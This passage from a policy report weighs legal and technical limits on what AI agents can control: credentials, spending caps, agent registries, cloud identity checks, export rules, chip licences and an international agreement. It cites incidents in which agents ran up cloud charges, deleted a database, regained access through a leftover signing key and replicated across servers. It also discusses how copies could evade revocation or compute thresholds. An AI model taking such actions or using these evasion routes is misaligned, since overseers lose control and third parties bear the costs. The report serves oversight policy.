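The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contradicts this. Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which require the state's "authorization and continuing supervision". Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. If the United States registers the Starmind satellites, they will remain under US jurisdiction wherever they are. Article VI does not require that a person gave the order, so a state could not easily escape responsibility by arguing that an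 AI system had acted alone.

Regulators also have practical ways to enforce these rules, because a satellite network needs a rocket, a launch site and ground stations, all of which are in some country. Swarm, an American startup, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket in January 2018 after the FCC refused permission. It later paid $900,000 to settle the case. The penalty shows that the law applied, but it came after the satellites were in orbit.

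The treaty is much weaker on what supervision involves, and it doesn't require a state to know what a satellite computes. Article XII lets states visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but they have no such right for satellites in Earth orbit. Article VIII also protects a satellite from foreign interference, so the United States could not lawfully take over a Chinese satellite merely because it suspected a runaway AI system on board. An operator who wanted light supervision could look for a country that supervises lightly.

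Even within the United States, it isn't settled who should supervise satellites. In July 2026 the FCC adopted new licensing rules that lean towards approving applications that meet set criteria. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026) reports that the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee and its senior Democrat objected to the collision-avoidance rules. They argued that the FCC manages radio frequencies and has no authority over safety in space. FCC chairman Brendan Carr replied that the commission may regulate debris to protect communications equipment in orbit.

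If collisions are at the edge of the FCC's authority, the behaviour of an AI system on board a satellite is further outside it. New Atlas lists orbits, backup frequencies, debris requirements and deadlines among the terms of the Starmind authorisation, but nothing about what the chips may run. The FCC licenses satellites mainly because they use radio. International rules define radio waves as those below 3,000 GHz, and communication lasers operate at around 200,000 GHz, well outside that definition. A company whose satellites used lasers and no radio would therefore weaken the main basis on which the FCC licenses them.

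Export controls have a similar gap. US rules don't count launching an item into space as an export, so a law requiring location checks on exported chips might not cover chips that SpaceX launches from Texas. A customer in a restricted country could try to rent time on them, as they could with chips in an American data centre.

Starmind would have a responsible state and an identifiable operator, so the claim of a legal vacuum is wrong about jurisdiction. It is closer to the truth about supervision, because neither the state nor the operator would have a clear duty to find out whether an AI system was using the satellites without permission.

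### What operators could disclose

States already publish some information about their satellites. Under a UN convention in force since 1976, the state that registers a satellite must report its basic orbit, the date and place of its launch, and its "general function". A state could satisfy that last requirement by writing "data processing", without disclosing how much computing the satellite can do.

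A licensing authority could ask for more without demanding customers' secrets. The operator could report each satellite's computing power, how many people or systems hold command keys, and whether a separate circuit can cut power to the chips. It could also report each time a satellite stopped responding to commands and how long it took to regain control. Those records would give the first real measurements of persistence in orbit.

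Regulators could also test the shutdown system. They might choose 100 satellites at random, tell the operator to switch off their chips, and use an infrared telescope to check that the radiators cool. If all 100 shut down, the regulators could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the network would fail to do so. In a network of a million, 3% is 30,000 satellites, or 3.6 GW of computing. Lowering the 3% bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

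## Rules and technical limits on what an AI system can hold

Long before anyone has to cut the power to a chip, operators and governments can restrict what an AI agent may do, whether its copies can open accounts, and who may rent it a machine. Few of these limits are law. The most significant one to take effect in 2026 is a US rule on renting out AI chips, which targets foreign companies rather than AI systems.

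The table gives the status of each limit in early December 2026 and the questions about control that it does most to address.

| Limit | Status | Main questions it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, spending caps, expiring credentials | Voluntary | How much the agent controls, and for how long |
| Registration of agents and their copies | Proposed | Whether people can take authority back |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required in some cases | How fast copies can rent machines |
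| US remote-access rule | In force | How much computing a foreign company can rent |
| International agreement on superintelligence | Proposed | How much computing anyone can use for training |
| Licences to run a chip | Proposed | How long a chip works without approval |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports binding duties | Who learns of an incident, and when |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Who checks the developer |

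### Permissions, caps and expiring credentials

Stix and colleagues recommend restricting three things outside the model: the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions. The deployment context is where people use the system, such as an office or the control room of a power grid, and affordances are the tools and resources it can reach. Stix and colleagues argue for starting with these restrictions because an operator can already withhold a credential, while nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model will misbehave.

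A spending cap would have limited the charges in the DN42 case. The agent ran up $6,531.30 in about a day, or roughly $272 an hour, and at that rate a $100 cap would have stopped it after about 22 minutes. To enforce the cap, Amazon would have had to count charges as they arose and refuse new machines once the total reached $100, because a warning on the next bill would have come too late. A cap would not have helped PocketOS, since deleting a database costs nothing. PocketOS needed a credential that worked only in the test environment and backups that no agent could delete.

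Expiring credentials limit how long access lasts. If an agent's credential expires every hour and the agent can't renew it by itself, the agent keeps access for at most an hour after losing its approval, or 30 minutes on average if approvals end at random times. This limit fails if the agent can use the credential to create another one that lasts longer. At OpenAI, agents regained access with a signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

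Some limits are enforced from outside the computer that the agent uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that Nvidia launched in September 2026. The platform confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Without the separate hardware, an agent with full control of its own machine could switch off the software that confines it.

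The main objection to strict permissions is that they make agents less useful. If an agent takes 100 actions an hour, five of them need approval, and each approval takes three minutes, a person spends 15 minutes of every hour on that agent. Anthropic reported running roughly 30,000 agents at a time on one platform, which at that rate would require 7,500 people approving actions around the clock. Many of them would soon approve without reading. It makes more sense to reserve approval for the few actions that nobody could undo in time, and to rely on caps and expiry for the rest.

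### Registering agents and revoking their copies

Existing login systems can show that an agent exists and that somebody gave it technical authorisation. Blycha and colleagues argue that these systems can't show who is legally responsible for the agent or whether its authority was valid. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry ties each agent to at least one legal person, such as a company. The agent also carries machine-readable legal terms, and software checks each action against those terms while the agent works.

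Revocation under AULA ends an agent's authority, and Blycha and colleagues call it a "legal kill switch". Their definition of an agent covers copies that an agent makes of itself, but revocation can reach every copy only if each one can be traced to the same registration. One way to do this would be to derive each copy's credential from its parent's, so that revoking one credential also revokes all of its descendants. An administrator could then revoke a chain of seven generations, the longest that the experimental worm produced, without finding any of the copies.

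However, revocation removes a copy's authority without stopping the copy. A revoked agent could no longer deal with services that check the registry, and one that rented its server would stop when the lease ended. Revocation would not have affected the worm, which ran on machines it had broken into and needed no account. A copy trying to avoid revocation also has no reason to register. AULA would therefore do much more to limit control delegated to an agent than control the agent had taken. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among AULA's limits and leave a formal threat model and empirical tests for later work.

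One proposal is for organisations to admit only registered agents, which would put pressure on unregistered ones. A very high share of organisations would have to take part for this to work. If 90% of hosting companies refused unregistered agents, an agent that tried companies at random would need ten attempts on average to find one that accepted it.

Whoever ran the registry would also hold a lot of power. A government could use it to shut out a critic's agents, and a dominant company could use it against competitors. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry but list its governance as an open question. Requiring a court order for every revocation would protect owners from abuse but would be too slow to stop an agent that can copy itself in under an hour. A registrar could instead suspend an agent immediately but would have to justify the suspension to a court within a day or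 two.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Companies that rent out computers could check who their customers are, as banks do. In RepliBench, every model failed such a know-your-customer (KYC) check, though later models may do better.

US export rules already require some checks of this kind. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licences to export certain AI chips to China, including that the recipient use rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The proposal would not have required customers inside the United States to identify themselves.

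An identity check would work best against copies that rent their own machines. The self-funding servers that Dogariu and Pouwelse tested all rented through a single hosting market. If that market had required a verified person for each new lease, the network could not have grown without one, and its existing servers would have shut down as their leases ran out. The check would not have helped in the DN42 case, where a real customer had given the agent a genuine account. To cover such cases, a provider would have to ask whether an agent operates the account and who can stop it.

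Checking everyone who rents a chip would be intrusive, since a student can rent one for a dollar or two an hour. A provider could exempt customers who rent only a few chips, but if the limit were 16, each exempt account could run 16 copies of the model from the Palisade experiment, which needs only one chip.

### The US remote-access rule

Since 2022 the United States has tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

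The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

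The threshold is access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* supports this figure, because it equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The threshold is therefore

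$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}.$$

The Vanguard USA (2026) quotes a TechCrunch estimate of about 750. A company with 760 chips could run 95 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy. The chips would draw less than a megawatt, too little for satellites to detect reliably, so enforcement depends mostly on records. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

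WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

The rule also applies to hardware already sold. If a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later rents them to a restricted one, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a centre already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027. BIS does not define "significant volume".

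Suppliers also have to check beyond the immediate customer. The rule covers a data centre that serves a permitted company if that company trains models for a restricted one or provides models to it. If the data centre can't or won't say enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those online shops use.

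BIS may not have the authority for all of this. It previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this power, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale concludes that the legal basis for some parts of the rule is unclear. Moran reports that Nvidia has said it would support legislation to authorise the new rules, so Congress may settle the question.

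### What a rule on AI-directed chips would need

An AI agent has no headquarters, so if it runs unapproved jobs through an Ohio company's account, the customer is American and the remote-access rule does not apply. The rule also covers only data centres abroad, but most of the 2026 incidents began on infrastructure that AI companies or their testers ran for their own tests.

The threshold is suited to regulating a company that trains large models, but not a population of copies. It adds up chips across data centres only if these are "linked", meaning that they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Separate copies of a finished model do not need the links that training requires, so an agent could run 700 chips at each of three unconnected sites, 2,100 in total, without reaching the threshold. The threshold also measures how fast the chips are, but not how long they are used. A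 customer with 700 chips for a year uses about 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one with 800 chips for a day uses 19,200 and exceeds it.

Several parts of the rule could still serve as a model for a rule on AI-directed use. Just as suppliers now have to look for the customer's customer, the new rule could require data centres to trace each large job to a named person, as in the compute ledger suggested earlier. It could treat handing a running job from an engineer to an agent as a change of use, because control changes even though the hardware stays in the same place. Missing information could count against the operator here too, who would have to suspend or report any job that nobody could explain.

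Such a rule would need a threshold in chip-hours over a set period, added up across all the sites where one agent or its copies run. It would also have to apply at home. The burden would be moderate for large AI companies, which already schedule their jobs centrally. Tracing would be much harder for a cloud provider that can't see inside its customers' programs, but the provider could require customers to keep these records themselves and audit a sample.

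### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, have drafted much stricter limits. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

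The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a run uses. It would ban runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Smaller runs would need neither. Some existing models were trained with more compute than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

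Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. The reason for such a low limit becomes clearer with a calculation. At half its maximum 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so 16 of them need about

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 625{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or a week, to reach the level at which monitoring begins. They would need two years to reach the banned level. The 760 chips that a restricted company can rent under the US rule without triggering a licence would get there in about 15 days.

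Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later distinguish training from running a finished model, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to power them off. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, as the remote-access rule does when information is missing, but the penalty is much harsher.

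More efficient algorithms would gradually make a fixed cap less effective. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a training run at the cap could match DeepSeek-R1's original training after about 15 months. To keep the same limit on ability after three years, the coalition would have to lower the cap to about $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could do that much computing in four weeks, so the limit on chips would have to fall too. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that produces better algorithms and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, and this part would require far more surveillance of individual researchers.

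Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think these drawbacks are justified because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. A reader who thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller could accept the same facts and reasonably reject the agreement. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

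The agreement would limit successors to existing models much better than copies of them. Anyone could still run downloaded models on up to 16 unmonitored chips, and a worm that occupied single chips on thousands of servers would never form a forbidden cluster. Scher and colleagues designed the agreement to stop the training of more capable systems, so this gap reflects its purpose more than a mistake. But a government could comply fully and still have agents spreading through its networks.

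### Licences to run a chip

Some researchers want each advanced chip to need a renewable licence to keep working. In 2024 James Petrie published a design for this called offline licensing.

1. A regulator signs a digital licence that lets one particular chip run for a limited time or amount of computing.
2. The chip checks the signature with a key stored inside it and starts a counter.
3. When the counter runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

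The owner can deliver the run licence by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. The Chip Security Act would help locate chips, but a run licence would disable a smuggled chip even if its owner never connected it to a network. With a 30-day licence, a chip stolen at a random time would work for another 15 days on average.

Run licences would do less against an unauthorised copy, because each licence covers a chip rather than a particular job. If a hidden copy of a model were running on a hospital's server, a regulator who renewed the server's licence every month would also let the copy keep running. To limit how long the copy ran, somebody would have to notice it first or make renewal depend on an account of what the chip had been doing.

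Petrie argues that a firmware update could add licensing to some existing chips, including the H100. Honest owners might install it if the law required them to, but smugglers would not. If the world's stock of about 20 million frontier chips doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, the older chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, but they could still number 20 million. Petrie also warns that an attacker with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat a licence enforced by firmware, although this would be hard to do reliably on thousands of chips.

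The objection about power is more serious for this limit than for any other. Whoever signs the licences could switch off a country's hospitals and banks along with a runaway agent, and a thief who stole the signing key could license anything. Splitting the key would reduce both dangers. If any three of five keyholders can sign together, and each has an independent 10% chance of being bribed or hacked in a given year, the chance that at least three are compromised that year is about 0.9%. But any three could also shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, so choosing the keyholders would be a major political decision.

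### The EU Code and the White House accord

Limits on developers are closer to existing law. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, while Meta declined in 2025. The Code lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Signatories must define an acceptable level of risk in advance, test their models against it, and not proceed if the risk is too high. The Code sets no numerical limit on the chips, dollars or machines that an AI system may control.

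Its reporting deadlines are more specific. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and the Code includes cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access between 10 and 40 days after learning of it. If the case counted as serious, that would have missed a five-day deadline. The deadline would not have helped during the weeks before OpenAI knew about the access, because it starts only when the company finds out.

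On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on what it calls super intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It extends outside checking to companies that have not promised embedded evaluators. None of the three measures in itself limits what an agent can reach, though an auditor who could inspect a company's compute records might find out what the agent can reach.

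Courts may add pressure that voluntary commitments lack. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about safety. Lawyers disagree over whether anyone who deploys an agent should face strict liability, which would make them pay for harm it causes even if they weren't careless. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents unless companies could manage and insure the risk. To set a premium, an insurer would want to know how much the agent can spend, which machines it can reach and how quickly the operator can cut it off.
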